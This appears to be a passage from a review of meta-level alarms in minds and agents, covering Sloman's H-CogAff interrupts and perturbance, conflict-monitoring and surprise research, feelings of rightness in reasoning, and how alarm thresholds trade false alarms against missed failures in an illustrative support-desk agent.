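Because deliberation can handle so little at once, H-CogAff places a filter in front of it. According to Beaudoin and colleagues, fast processes give each new concern a level of insistence, a rough estimate of its importance and urgency. The concern reaches deliberation only if its insistence exceeds the filter's current threshold. An agent under attack will have a high threshold, so it may never consider a rare source of energy it notices, even if it is hungry. The filter need not use a single number, however. A parent might learn to let through any apparent threat to her child, whatever else she is doing.

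In Sloman's account, meta-management decides when alarms may interrupt, for instance by adjusting the threshold an alarm must pass. It can raise the threshold during urgent and intricate work, when losing its place would set the agent back, and lower it when an interruption would do little harm. A strong enough alarm may still pass a raised threshold.

If an alarm is supposed to detect bad thinking, raising its threshold for urgent plans is a weakness. An agent that wrongly believes its plan is urgent will raise the threshold and may shut out the warning that the plan is failing. The book chapter *Emotions and desires as interrupts* argues that interrupts have to be largely outside conscious control, since they often need to stop consciously controlled action. Weakening them because they are disturbing would defeat that purpose.

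Limiting how high the threshold can rise is a better compromise than fixing it, because a fixed threshold would let trivial warnings disrupt delicate work. Norman's warehouse program has such a ceiling, so sufficiently important goals always get through. A designer could also allow meta-management to postpone an alarm for a few minutes but never to cancel it.

### One alarm from detection to resumed work

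Suppose a support desk uses an agent with this architecture. A customer reports that a database is refusing connections. The agent's deliberative layer plans to restart the database, test the connection, read the last line of the log, and repeat these steps if the test fails. Meanwhile, the reactive layer sorts new messages.

1. **Detection.** The alarm receives a short record of every command and its result. After three rounds with the same commands and the same results, the record matches a stored pattern for lack of progress. The alarm produces a signal with an insistence of 0.7, without any explanation of what is wrong.
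2. **Filtering.** It is a quiet afternoon, and meta-management has set the threshold at 0.5, so the signal gets through. During a regional outage the threshold might have been 0.8. The agent would then have continued until further repetitions had pushed the signal above it.
3. **Interruption.** The alarm blocks the fourth restart and suspends the plan. The agent saves its place in the plan, the results so far and the purpose of each step. The alarm also signals perception to fetch the whole log and signals action to hold any command that would change the customer's system.
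4. **Redirection.** Meta-management examines the suspended plan. The plan assumes that a restart will clear the fault, which three restarts have failed to do. Meta-management drops this assumption and directs deliberation to look for another cause. The full log shows that the disk is full.
5. **Resumption.** With the customer's permission, the agent deletes old temporary files. It then checks that its saved information is still correct, since the customer may have changed something in the meantime, and returns to the plan at the connection test. The test succeeds, and the agent closes the ticket.

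The alarm contributed very little information. It detected repetition, and slower processes handled everything else. But without the alarm, nothing would have triggered those processes, because each restart was a reasonable step in the plan and the plan had no rule for giving up.

An alarm need not stop the work completely. Beaudoin and colleagues suggest that it can also change how deliberation runs, for example by making the agent more vigilant, its reasoning more careful or its thinking more abstract. At step 3, the alarm could have let the plan continue but required the agent to read the full log before each restart. If the alarm is false, this is less disruptive than stopping, because the agent keeps its place and loses only a little time. If the alarm is right and the next command would do damage, slowing down may not prevent it.

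The example also assumes that the alarm fires once. If it had kept firing on the same old record during step 4, the agent might never have finished reading the log. Simon described this problem in people. Intense stimuli that persist can keep interrupting a person's response to them, so that the person never manages an organised reaction.

### Perturbance: concerns that keep coming back

Beaudoin calls a more general form of this problem *perturbance*, a state in which insistent concerns tend to disrupt or influence deliberation even if meta-management tries to keep them out. The agent may have rejected a concern or postponed it, but the concern keeps coming back.

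The term became better known through *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes* by Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996), which used it to analyse grief. Mild cases occur in everyday thought. In a *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*, Lloyd recalls thinking about the paper while his one-year-old daughter opened and closed a cabinet door. He thought how terrible it would be to lose a loved one, felt a pang of love for her, and could think no further about the paper.

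Grief can interrupt a person's other thinking for months, and so can limerence, the early phase of romantic love in which thoughts of the other person keep intruding. Beaudoin and colleagues cite a diary whose writer complained that every thought led back to the loved one, however hard the writer tried to direct it elsewhere.

Perturbance can occur even when every part of the architecture works as designed. The processes that assign insistence are quick and separate from deliberation, so a concern can remain just as insistent after the agent has rejected it. Recording the rejection would help only partly. When a similar concern arose, the quick processes would have to distinguish the old concern from a new one that deserved attention, which may itself require deliberation.

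Insistence can also be badly wrong. Beaudoin and colleagues give the extreme case of a tune stuck in one's head, which gets through the filter even though it may be neither important nor urgent.

Sloman and his colleagues compare perturbance to thrashing in a computer's operating system. When too many programs share too little memory, the computer can spend more time moving their data in and out of memory than running them. Thrashing is an unintended side effect of running several programs with limited resources, and adding memory reduces it.

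People in a perturbant state are often aware that they have lost control of their attention. In Nelson and Narens's terms, they can still monitor their attention but not control it. Sloman points out that an agent without meta-management could not be in this state, since it would have no control of its attention to lose.

A meta-level alarm can cause perturbance in an artificial agent, a state in which a rejected concern keeps returning. If the agent checks a warning and finds nothing wrong, the pattern that set off the alarm may still be present, and the alarm will fire again. An alarm could also detect perturbance by counting how often a rejected concern returns without new evidence. Counting interruptions alone would not be enough, because a concern may take up part of the agent's capacity and slow its thinking without ever stopping it. Beaudoin and colleagues allow for this, whereas Simon's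 theory treats emotion as an interruption of a central processor.

Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996), in another commentary on the paper by Wright and colleagues, criticised its notions of perturbance and self-control. They also objected that it reduced the role of grief to a need for cognitive reorganisation and neglected other functions grief might have for a person's feelings and motives. If they are right, some recurring thoughts are useful, and a monitor that suppressed them all as malfunctions would do harm, because how often a thought returns does not show whether it is useful.

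### Does an intelligent agent need emotion?

Simon equated emotion with the interrupt mechanism. By his definition, any agent that can interrupt its processing to respond to urgent needs has something like emotion. Later writers disagreed about whether emotion is a necessary part of an intelligent system or a side effect of other parts, and the answer affects what a designer should build.

Damasio argued in 1994 that intelligence needs emotion, based on his observation that certain kinds of frontal lobe damage removed some of a patient's emotions and also undermined the patient's ability to manage their life. Sloman replied that the conclusion does not follow, because the damage might have disabled a mechanism for controlling attention that both the emotions and the ability depend on. He compared this to a fault that allows a computer to run only one program at a time. The fault would end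 thrashing and also the benefits of running several programs at once, but it would not follow that a useful operating system needs a thrashing mechanism.

Sloman and Monica Croucher argued in 1981 that an intelligent agent with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs interrupt mechanisms, and that these make some emotional states possible. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004), Sloman complains that many readers took them to mean that intelligence requires emotion. He also thinks that much of the dispute depends on what "emotion" means. An agent obviously needs emotions to act if the word covers every goal and preference, but if it means one process disrupting another, emotions can interfere with sensible decisions. He still accepts that some emotions, such as aggression in defence of a nest, have an important biological role.

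Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck made the most direct criticism of Sloman's architecture in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind* (2002). They admired the architecture but thought it incomplete and "perhaps ultimately unworkable" unless emotion had a more central role. They proposed a dedicated emotion mechanism to coordinate the layers, guide the agent in new situations, and help it learn meanings and goals from experience. Without one, they argued, a designer would have to anticipate every conflict between processes and specify a response to each.

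They also appealed to evidence from psychology. Manipulating people's emotional states in experiments affects their memory, perception and attention. Positive emotion helps with learning and problem-solving, which is hard to explain if emotions come only from alarms and conflicts over resources. Guilt, one of Sloman's examples of an emotion that need not involve the body, comes with measurable stress responses.

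The evidence about positive emotion is the strongest part of this case, because an alarm that stays silent when processing is going well offers no obvious explanation for it. But this evidence shows only that emotion can improve human thinking, not that every intelligent agent needs it. The argument about the designer's burden is weaker against Sloman than it looks, because his alarms can be trained, so a designer need not list every case in advance. Sloman's reply to Damasio shows that brain damage could have removed both abilities by disabling a shared mechanism, but not that this happened.

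Some of the disagreement is about names. Alvarado and colleagues remark that a coordinating mechanism would function the same way if it were not called emotional. In a sympathetic commentary that Beaudoin reproduces in *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden summarised the 1996 paper as showing that emotions, "as controlling and scheduling mechanisms", are essential to any complex intelligent system. Sloman rejected a similar reading, but he would have little reason to object if emotions simply are those mechanisms.

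Sloman's alarm intervenes when something seems wrong, whereas the mechanism that Alvarado and colleagues want would guide the agent all the time. An agent could have both, but it needs only the alarm to detect and interrupt a failing process.

### What was built and what stayed on paper

By 1967, some programs already contained parts of Simon's theory. Chess programs used rules like his four for ending a goal. EPAM, a model of rote learning, had a simple interrupt. It simulated an experiment in which a rotating drum shows a learner one nonsense syllable at a time. When the drum turned, the program could interrupt its learning to attend to the new syllable. This meets both of Simon's requirements for an interrupt, but the alarm responds to an event outside the program, which is no evidence that the learning has gone wrong.

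H-CogAff remained largely a design sketch. Wright and colleagues presented their 1996 version as an early stage in the search for a better architecture and did not claim it described the real causal structure of the human mind. Boden wrote in her commentary that implementation studies were just beginning. In 2001 Sloman said a full implementation was a long way off, and in 2004 he called H-CogAff too simple to take seriously as a model of human minds.

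The Birmingham group built a toolkit called SimAgent, which it had used since about 1994. It lets a programmer run reactive, deliberative and meta-management components at the same time, each with its own working memory. A rule can read from one memory and change another, so one component can monitor and control the next. SimAgent does not impose H-CogAff or any other architecture, so a program written with it does not necessarily test Sloman's design.

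Programmers have also used parts of H-CogAff in more limited systems, including agents for computer games, a model of how infants become attached to their carers, and Catriona Kennedy's intrusion detector, in which several monitors watch one another. Sloman's 2001 and 2004 papers give no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the global alarm, so his claims about its speed and errors rest on engineering arguments. In 2020, Beaudoin and colleagues wrote that their theory of motives still needed more concepts, and more precise ones, implemented in software.

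## Conflict, surprise and the feeling of being right in human thinking

Simon and Sloman explained how an alarm could interrupt a mind but wrote less about which signals would show that the mind's processing was failing. Experiments on people have since tested three candidates: conflict between possible responses, surprise, and how right an answer feels.

### Conflict between responses

In the Stroop task, people name the ink color of a word, such as RED printed in green. They are slower on *incongruent* trials like this one than on *congruent* trials, where the word and the ink match. To say "green", they must resist the habit of reading, which requires cognitive control, the ability to favor the processing a task requires over stronger habits. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, pointed out that most theories described the effects of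 control without explaining what triggers it. This leaves control as a homunculus, a little person in the head who "just knows" when to step in.

People adjust their level of control during a task rather than setting the right amount in advance. The word interferes more on the first one or two trials of a block than on later ones, and after an error people tend to respond more slowly and more accurately. Some process must therefore be measuring how well the task is going.

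Botvinick and colleagues proposed that this process measures conflict. Mental processes that run in parallel can interfere with each other wherever their pathways cross, as when someone tries to read aloud while typing from dictation. One of the main functions of control is to prevent this, so interference is a sign of too little control. The same idea had appeared earlier in Soar, a cognitive architecture from the 1980s that starts problem-solving when it reaches an impasse, such as a choice between incompatible rules.

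To put a number on conflict, Botvinick and colleagues borrowed Hopfield's formula for the energy of a neural network:

*E* = −Σᵢ Σⱼ *aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ*

Here *aᵢ* and *aⱼ* are the activities of two response units, and *wᵢⱼ* is the strength of the connection between them. Incompatible responses inhibit each other, so *wᵢⱼ* is negative and the minus sign makes the result positive. The conflict is zero if only one response is active and greatest when both are fully active.

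Princeton University's *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)* presents a later implementation of the model, with connection weights we can use to work through a trial. Word units drive the responses with a weight of 2.5 and color units with a weight of 1.5, which reflects people's greater practice at reading. Competing units inhibit each other with a weight of −2. The activities below are only illustrative.

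1. The word RED appears in green ink. Attention to color has raised the unit for green ink to 0.9 and kept the unit for the word "red" down to 0.4.
2. The response "green" receives 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, and the response "red" receives 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.00. Both become active.
3. At the moment when their activities are 0.6 and 0.4, the conflict is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, counting the pair once.
4. If the word had been GREEN, both inputs would have gone to the response "green", for a total of 2.35. With activities of 0.9 for "green" and 0.05 for "red", the conflict would have been only 0.09.

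The model then uses the conflict on one trial to set the control for the next. Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007), in *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis*, give the rule:

*C*(*t* + 1) = *λC*(*t*) + (1 − *λ*)(*αE*(*t*) + *β*)

*C*(*t*) is the strength of control on trial *t*. The constants *α* and *β* convert conflict to the scale of control, and *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. If control is at 3.0 and the latest conflict converts to 4.0, control rises to 3.5 with a *λ* of 0.5 but only to 3.05 with a *λ* of 0.95. Botvinick and colleagues used 0.5 to simulate the effect of the previous trial and 0.95 to simulate the effect of a whole list, in which people suffer less interference when incongruent trials are common.

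This measure is attractive for an alarm because it can be computed without knowing the right answer. But for the same reason, it can miss errors. If attention lapses and "red" reaches 0.9 while "green" stays at 0.05, the conflict is 0.09, exactly as on the easy trial, and the person says the wrong color without hesitation. The measure can also produce false alarms. In another simulation, Botvinick and colleagues gave a network the first two letters of a four-letter word to complete. Conflict was higher and lasted longer than when the network read a whole word, because several words fitted, even though any of them would have been correct.

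Blais and colleagues found that the model could not account for an experiment by Jacoby, Lindsay and Hessels. Half of all trials in the experiment were congruent, but some words usually appeared in a matching color and others usually did not. People showed a larger Stroop effect, the extra time an incongruent trial takes, for the mostly congruent words. The original model uses the conflict signal to adjust attention to all colors together, so it should not reproduce this difference. In 1,000 simulated lists, its Stroop effect was nearly the same for both kinds of item, at 164.2 processing cycles for mostly congruent items and 163.5 for mostly incongruent ones. When Blais and colleagues let conflict adjust attention to each color separately, the effects were 191.5 and 161.3 cycles. An alarm of this kind would therefore have to record which item caused the conflict as well as how much conflict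 there was.

### What the brain evidence supports

The main evidence for a conflict monitor in people comes from the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Brain scans show that it is more active on incongruent than on congruent Stroop trials, and also when people choose among several equally acceptable responses or make errors. Botvinick and colleagues argued that all three situations involve conflict. They added a conflict-measuring unit to three published network models without altering the models' parameters, and the unit was most active in the same conditions as the ACC. They acknowledged that their choice of models was not neutral, because the models all shared the theory's basic assumptions about how the mind processes information.

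The theory also predicts that the ACC should respond more strongly to an incongruent trial when such trials are rare, because people relax and weaker control allows more conflict. Members of the same group found this difference in brain scans. In *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*, Kerns, Cohen and colleagues tested whether conflict leads to any adjustment at all. After controlling for stimulus repetition, they found that conflict-related activity in the ACC predicted later adjustments in control. In 2026, researchers were still redesigning the task to reduce confounds, as in *Conflict adaptation in a confound-minimized face-word Stroop task*.

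The error-related negativity is a dip in voltage at the middle of the front of the scalp. *A chronometric relationship between circuits underlying learning and error monitoring* places it 50 to 100 milliseconds after a wrong action. According to the conflict theory, when a person presses the wrong button too early, her brain continues to process the stimulus, so the correct response becomes active while the wrong one is still fading. If the wrong response has an activity of 0.8 and the correct one 0.2 at the button press, and both are at 0.6 shortly afterwards, the conflict rises from 0.32 to 0.72. *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* (2022) notes that this produces an alarm without a structure that has to detect the error itself. The alarm depends on the correct response becoming active soon after the wrong one, which is likely in a task with buttons and colors but unlikely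 with a mistaken business plan.

The signal's timing is a problem for this explanation. Correct trials can also involve conflict, and they produce a smaller version of the signal. But in simulations the conflict peaks after the response on errors and before it on correct trials, whereas the brain signal follows the response in both cases. The review *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior* (2023) describes years of strong debate and mixed results. According to a competing theory, the signal reflects the difference between the outcome a person expected and the one that occurred.

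Alexander and Brown (2014), in *A general role for medial prefrontal cortex in event prediction*, extend this idea of violated expectation to most of the region's activity. In their model, the region learns to predict events and responds when a predicted event fails to occur:

*ω* = Σᵢ max(0, *Pᵢ* − *Eᵢ*)

*Pᵢ* is how strongly event *i* is predicted, and *Eᵢ* is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Suppose that three-quarters of the trials are congruent and a person's predictions match these frequencies. The signal is then 0.75 on an incongruent trial, all of it from the congruent event that did not occur, but only 0.25 on a congruent trial. The model therefore explains the stronger response to rare incongruent trials without a measure of conflict.

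The two theories make different predictions when most trials are incongruent. Alexander and Brown's model then produces a larger signal on congruent trials because they are unexpected, even though they involve almost no conflict. When both types are equally frequent, the model still produces more activity on incongruent trials, because an incongruent stimulus raises several predictions at once that cannot all come true. The model also tracks how often each pair of colors is incongruent, so it produces an item-level pattern without the change that Blais and colleagues had to make.

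Prediction does not fully explain activity in the anterior cingulate cortex either. Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*, cite studies that found activity there during mentally demanding tasks even after accounting for surprise. They propose that the region learns how much control is worth the effort and uses surprise to update what it has learned. Their model, with parameters unchanged from earlier work, reproduced brain activity from three tasks. Neither a pure prediction theory nor a pure control theory could explain the activity in all three.

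The dispute continued into 2026, when *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* questioned the evidence from an experiment that had favored learning models of the region over a control model. Vriens and colleagues based one of their three tests on that experiment, so the criticism affects their work too. *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex* (2024) raises a more basic objection. It criticises theories that give one part of the brain powers close to those of a whole person, and calls the conflict detector "surprisingly enduring". A detector can explain what triggers control, but a theory that then relies on an all-purpose controller to resolve the conflict still leaves a homunculus unexplained.

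Conflict between responses may be a useful warning in an artificial agent even if the ACC computes something else, so designers can try it before that question is settled. The brain scans are weaker evidence that people rely on such an alarm, because most of them would look the same if the ACC tracked surprise.

### Surprise: stop first, then look

Surprise differs from conflict because it requires a prediction. In 2006, Peter Dayan and Angela Yu proposed that the brain signals certain surprises with norepinephrine, a chemical that cells in the brainstem release across much of the brain. As *The functional role of the inferior parietal lobe* summarises the proposal, a brief burst of firing in these cells signals an uncertain event within a task and interrupts the default state, whereas a change in their steady background rate signals that the task or its context has changed. For example,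 the default state of a guard watching a security screen is waiting. If a figure appears at the gate, a burst should end that state. If the camera has switched to another building, all her expectations need to change.

The second example is closer to a meta-level alarm. An event that departs far enough from a person's predictions is evidence that the predictions come from a bad model, and the remedy is to replace the model. Zhao, Chait and colleagues (2019), in *Pupil-linked phasic arousal evoked by violation but not emergence of regularity*, tested whether norepinephrine rises after such failures. They played people rapid sequences of sounds and measured their pupils, which widen with norepinephrine-related arousal. Their pupils widened when a regular pattern broke down but not when one emerged from disorder. Both are changes in the sound, but only the breakdown contradicts predictions that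 had been accurate.

People can also be surprised when nothing changes. *Pupil diameter encodes the idiosyncratic, cognitive complexity of belief updating* suggests that an unexpected lack of change can trigger the same kind of reset as a sudden change. If a software agent predicts that restarting a database will help, and the result is the same afterward, it should be surprised in this sense.

Both studies measured pupils, which are only an indirect sign of norepinephrine, and examined when the interrupt occurs rather than how it affects ongoing thought. Earlier work had shown that surprising events slow people's movements and briefly make even uninvolved muscles less ready to act, as happens when a person deliberately stops a movement. Wessel, Jenkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Surprise disrupts cognition via a fronto-basal ganglia suppressive mechanism*, tested whether the same suppression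 also affects thought.

Twenty volunteers memorised a string of consonants, held it in mind for a couple of seconds, and then judged whether a second string was the same. Just before the test, they heard a sound. It was a familiar tone on 80% of trials and a snatch of birdsong of the same length and volume on the rest. The comparison used only trials with the same delay, 36 of each kind per person. Accuracy was 77.9% after the tone and 71.4% after the birdsong, an average difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* = 0.78). In a second group of 20, accuracy fell from 80% to 75.4%, a smaller effect (*d* = 0.49).

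The birdsong also became less surprising as the experiment went on. Wessel and colleagues calculated how much each birdsong changed the estimated probability of hearing another. If birdsong has played on 1 of the first 10 trials and plays again on the eleventh, the estimate rises from 10% to 18%. If it has played on 20 of the first 100 trials, one more raises the estimate only from 20% to 20.8%. By this measure, the birdsongs that preceded memory errors were more surprising than those that preceded correct answers (*d* = 0.77 in the first group and 0.91 in the second).

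To test for a shared brake, the second group also did a stopping task while electrodes recorded their brain activity. They responded to arrows as fast as they could, but on a third of the trials the arrow turned red and they had to hold back. Wessel and colleagues isolated the signal that went with successful stopping, then looked for it in the recordings from the memory task. That signal was more active after birdsong than after the tone. In the 14 people with enough errors to analyse, its activity statistically accounted for part of the link between surprise and forgetting. Recordings from inside the brains of seven patients with Parkinson's disease gave a similar result for the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure involved in stopping movement.

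The order of events resembles Sloman's design, in which an alarm interrupts first and slower processes then work out what has happened. The brain can detect a surprising sound within about 50 milliseconds. The braking of movement appears at about 150 milliseconds and has gone by 175. Signs of a deliberate shift of attention usually appear only at 250 to 300 milliseconds. Wessel and colleagues therefore suggest that the interruption allows attention to shift, rather than resulting from the shift.

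Their samples were small, and the statistical analysis does not prove that the brake caused the forgetting. Holding letters in mind also involves silent speech, so the experiment may have shown only that the brake affects thought that depends on the motor system. Later work supports parts of the account. In *Activation of Subthalamic Nucleus Stop Circuit Disrupts Cognitive Performance* (2020), mice had to remember a location during a delay, and they were slower, were less accurate and earned fewer rewards when given an unfamiliar cue. *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* (2019) found that the human brain tracks surprise separately for each sense, but that surprise in any of them engages a common inhibitory mechanism. An artificial agent could similarly connect many specialised detectors to one interrupt.

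These experiments have an important weakness as evidence for a meta-level alarm. The birdsong was an event in the world, and nothing was wrong with the volunteers' memorising until it interrupted them. As a signal of failed processing, every interruption was a false alarm, and each lowered accuracy by an average of five to seven percentage points. Surprise also misses any failure that the agent has come to expect. If a filter always discards a certain kind of message, an agent that learns from what passes the filter will predict that such messages do not arrive, and their absence will never surprise it.

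### The feeling of rightness

Conflict and surprise work over fractions of a second. For problems that take longer, psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic Type 1 processes, which supply a default answer, from slow, effortful Type 2 processes, which may replace it. According to Ackerman and Thompson (2017), the crucial issue for this view is when and why Type 2 processes begin. Valerie Thompson had argued in 2009 that metacognition explains this. In her framework, a fast process produces both an answer and a feeling of how right it is, and a weak feeling prompts more thought. Such feelings arise automatically, as *Metacognitive Feelings* explains, so this one could serve as an alarm without any extra reasoning.

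Thompson and her colleagues tested the idea in 2011 with what became known as the two-response method. A participant reads a problem, gives the first answer that comes to mind, and rates how right it feels. She can then reconsider for as long as she likes before giving a final answer. Suppose a room contains 995 accountants and 5 rock musicians, and one of them, chosen at random, has tattoos and stays up late. The description fits the stereotype of a musician, but the numbers make an accountant much more likely. A participant who feels only half sure of "musician" should take longer over her final answer than one who feels certain.

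People tend to spend longer rethinking an answer when it feels less right, according to several studies by Thompson and colleagues cited in the commentary *Rethinking fast and slow*. The commentary responds to critics who object to inferring types of thinking from response times, since a long response need not mean more deliberation. It argues that response times remain useful, particularly in research with experimental manipulations. The objection still has some force here, because a confusing problem could both weaken the feeling of rightness and lengthen the second response without either causing the other. The correlation therefore makes the feeling a good predictor of rethinking but does not establish that it is the cause. Asking people to rate the feeling may also make them reflect when they otherwise would not.

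*Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* (2018) explains Ackerman's Diminishing Criterion Model, which holds that the certainty people require before accepting an answer can fall as they work on a task. Someone who wants to be 80% sure after ten seconds might accept an answer at 60% after two minutes. Like Simon's rule of impatience, this keeps people from working indefinitely on problems they cannot solve. But it also means they may accept an answer late in a task that would have prompted more thought at the start.

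A more serious weakness is that the feeling depends partly on fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to mind. In the best-known example, the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. The wrong answer comes quickly because splitting $1.10 into $1 and 10 cents is easy, and the same ease makes it feel right.

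Many studies have found that quick answers feel more right and get less reflection, but it was unclear whether this depended on how quickly people thought of an answer or how quickly they gave it, for instance by typing. In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) report two experiments that varied how long it took to give the answer. They found no evidence that this affected either the feeling of rightness or the amount of reflection, so the speed of thinking of the answer is probably what matters.

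Judging an answer by its fluency, or how easily it comes to mind, is reasonable most of the time, because people usually produce answers they know well faster than guesses. It fails when a problem makes a wrong answer unusually easy to produce. The same ease then makes the person confident in that answer, so they get no warning of the error. An independent alarm would need some evidence other than how easily the answer came to mind.

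### Detecting a wrong answer without the right one

Some people who fall for the bat-and-ball problem seem to have evidence that their answer is wrong. The psychologist Wim De Neys and his colleagues compared the standard problem with an easy version that has no trap, such as one in which the bat simply costs $1. People who wrongly answered 10 cents on the standard problem were less confident, on average, than on the easy version. De Neys concluded that they had some sense of the conflict between their answer and the logic of the problem, even though they could not solve it. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) use the term *feeling of error* for a related experience, the sense that something went wrong.

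The comparison is flawed because the easy version also differs in wording. "Costs $1 more than the ball" is harder to process than "costs $1", and this alone could lower a person's confidence. An average can also hide people who noticed nothing. Many studies now pair misleading problems with versions in which the first intuition is correct. *The screen inferiority depends on test format in reasoning and meta-reasoning tasks*, for example, used such pairs with the two-response method to compare reading on screens and on paper.

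Even if people do detect the conflict, how they do so is hard to explain. On the traditional view, a fast process produces "10 cents" and only slow deliberation can produce "5 cents". A monitor that compared the two answers could therefore give a warning only after deliberation had finished. But the warning is supposed to determine whether deliberation starts, and it is no longer needed once the person has the right answer.

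The same problem occurs in theories of simple choices. *Phantom controllers* criticises a model in which people adjust their caution according to the difference in value between two options. The person is still trying to work out those values, and if she already knew them she would have nothing left to decide. Most models avoid this by using either information from the decision process itself, such as conflict or uncertainty, or the average rate of reward in the environment.

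De Neys's solution, which he set out in full in 2023, is that fast processes can produce both answers. Someone with enough practice at arithmetic may have a weak intuition that 10 cents cannot be right, or even that the answer is 5. Two-response experiments by De Neys and Bence Bago support this. People first answered under time pressure while remembering a pattern, which left them little opportunity to deliberate. Many of those who eventually solved the problem had already answered correctly the first time.

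In De Neys's model, each intuition has a strength, and the closer the strengths are, the greater the uncertainty. Deliberation begins when uncertainty rises above a threshold and stops when uncertainty falls back below it. This monitoring doesn't require knowing which intuition is correct. In a simple version, uncertainty is one minus the difference in strength. If "10 cents" has a strength of 0.9 and "5 cents" has 0.7, uncertainty is 0.8 and the person will probably stop to think. If "5 cents" has only 0.1, uncertainty is 0.2 and the person answers "10 cents" at once.

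This resembles the conflict measure of Botvinick and colleagues, but the two measures differ when both intuitions are weak. If both strengths are 0.1, uncertainty is at its maximum of 1, but conflict is only 0.02, using the same inhibitory weight of −2 as in the Stroop example. A person with no idea of the answer is uncertain without being strongly drawn to competing answers. The difference in strength is therefore better for catching guesses, because an alarm based on it would make her stop, while one based only on conflict would let her continue.

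The model removes the redundancy, but some failures still go undetected. A person who has never learned the relevant arithmetic may have no intuition that competes with "10 cents", so she will feel certain. The model also needs an independent measure of an intuition's strength. Without one, a researcher can explain any result afterwards by assuming that the strengths were close when people deliberated and far apart when they did not. Confidence ratings help only partly, because in the model low confidence results from close strengths, and fluency can also raise confidence.

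### A dedicated system or a set of learned habits?

The theories so far assume that people have mechanisms suited to monitoring their own thinking. Fletcher and Carruthers (2012), in *Metacognition and reasoning*, doubt that evolution produced a dedicated system for monitoring and controlling reasoning. They describe human meta-reasoning as a "cobbled-together skill", a mix of strategies that people work out themselves or learn from their culture. Together, these strategies do roughly what a dedicated system would do. For example, a student might learn to check her arithmetic by a second method, or a manager might learn to wait a day before making a decision.

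The strategies use abilities that have other functions. *Metacognition*, an introduction to research on the subject, explains that Fletcher and Carruthers include "mind-reading" among these abilities. Mind-reading is the ability to work out what other people think and want, and people can also use it to monitor their own reasoning. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (National Humanities Center, 2011), Carruthers argues that people interpret their own thoughts much as they interpret those of others. He cites experiments in which minor changes of context altered people's reports of their current attitudes. If he is right, a person's account of why she feels unsure may be a plausible guess rather than a direct observation of her own mind.

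One reply is that monitoring doesn't require any such interpretation. The philosopher Shea argues that feelings about a mental process can regulate it even if the thinker has no concept of memory, truth or confidence. A person can keep searching for a name because it feels close, without forming any belief about her memory. Shea still counts this as more than ordinary object-level processing, because the feeling concerns the process it regulates.

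The philosopher Joëlle Proust makes a similar case, partly from research on animals. In some experiments, an animal can decline a test it is likely to fail. Proust (2019) notes that many developmental psychologists resist this evidence because they take metacognition to mean reflecting on one's own mental states, which requires concepts of those states. She questions that assumption. In an interview with Marshall, she also discusses why she thinks Carruthers is wrong to conflate mind-reading with metacognition.

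These replies work best for the fast signals. Botvinick's measure is a sum of products, and computing it requires no concept of error. But Fletcher and Carruthers are writing about reasoning and decision-making, where a warning alone is seldom enough. A person who feels that 10 cents is wrong still has to know to write out the equation. The feelings Shea describes could prompt her to continue, but they would not supply the method, and people plausibly learn such methods at school.

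Evidence that would settle the matter is hard to find. People differ in how well they monitor and control their reasoning, and *Metareasoning* (2025), the overview of a special issue on the subject, expresses the hope that understanding these differences will help researchers design better training. But successful training would not show whether monitoring is a learned skill or a dedicated system that improves with practice, as eyesight and memory can for particular tasks. A stronger test would be whether training on one kind of problem also helps people detect errors on unrelated kinds. Such transfer would be more likely if people have a general monitoring system than if they have a collection of separate strategies, which should help mainly with the problems people learned them for.

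## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

Conflict, surprise and doubt all come in degrees, so an alarm based on them needs a rule for when to fire. The simplest rule is to fire when the warning score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is usually hard to choose because the scores of failing and sound runs overlap (a run is one complete attempt at a task). Some failing runs look normal and score lower than sound runs that look strange.

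Suppose the support desk computes a warning score for each of its agent's runs. Sound runs average 40 points and failing runs average 62. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them lie within 10 points of their average. Each threshold then gives a different mix of errors:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate (sound runs that trigger the alarm) | Detection rate (failing runs that trigger it) | Miss rate (failing runs that do not) |
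|---|---|---|---|
| 45.5 | 29% | 95% | 5% |
| 50 | 16% | 88% | 12% |
| 56.5 | 5% | 71% | 29% |
| 60 | 2% | 58% | 42% |

Moving the threshold reduces either false alarms or missed failures but increases the other. Reducing both requires a signal that separates failing runs from normal ones more clearly. For example, if failing runs averaged 72 points, a threshold of 56.5 would catch 94% of them with the same false-alarm rate.

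### What AUROC leaves out

Researchers often rate a warning score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on any one threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen failing run scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The support desk's score has an AUROC of 0.94.

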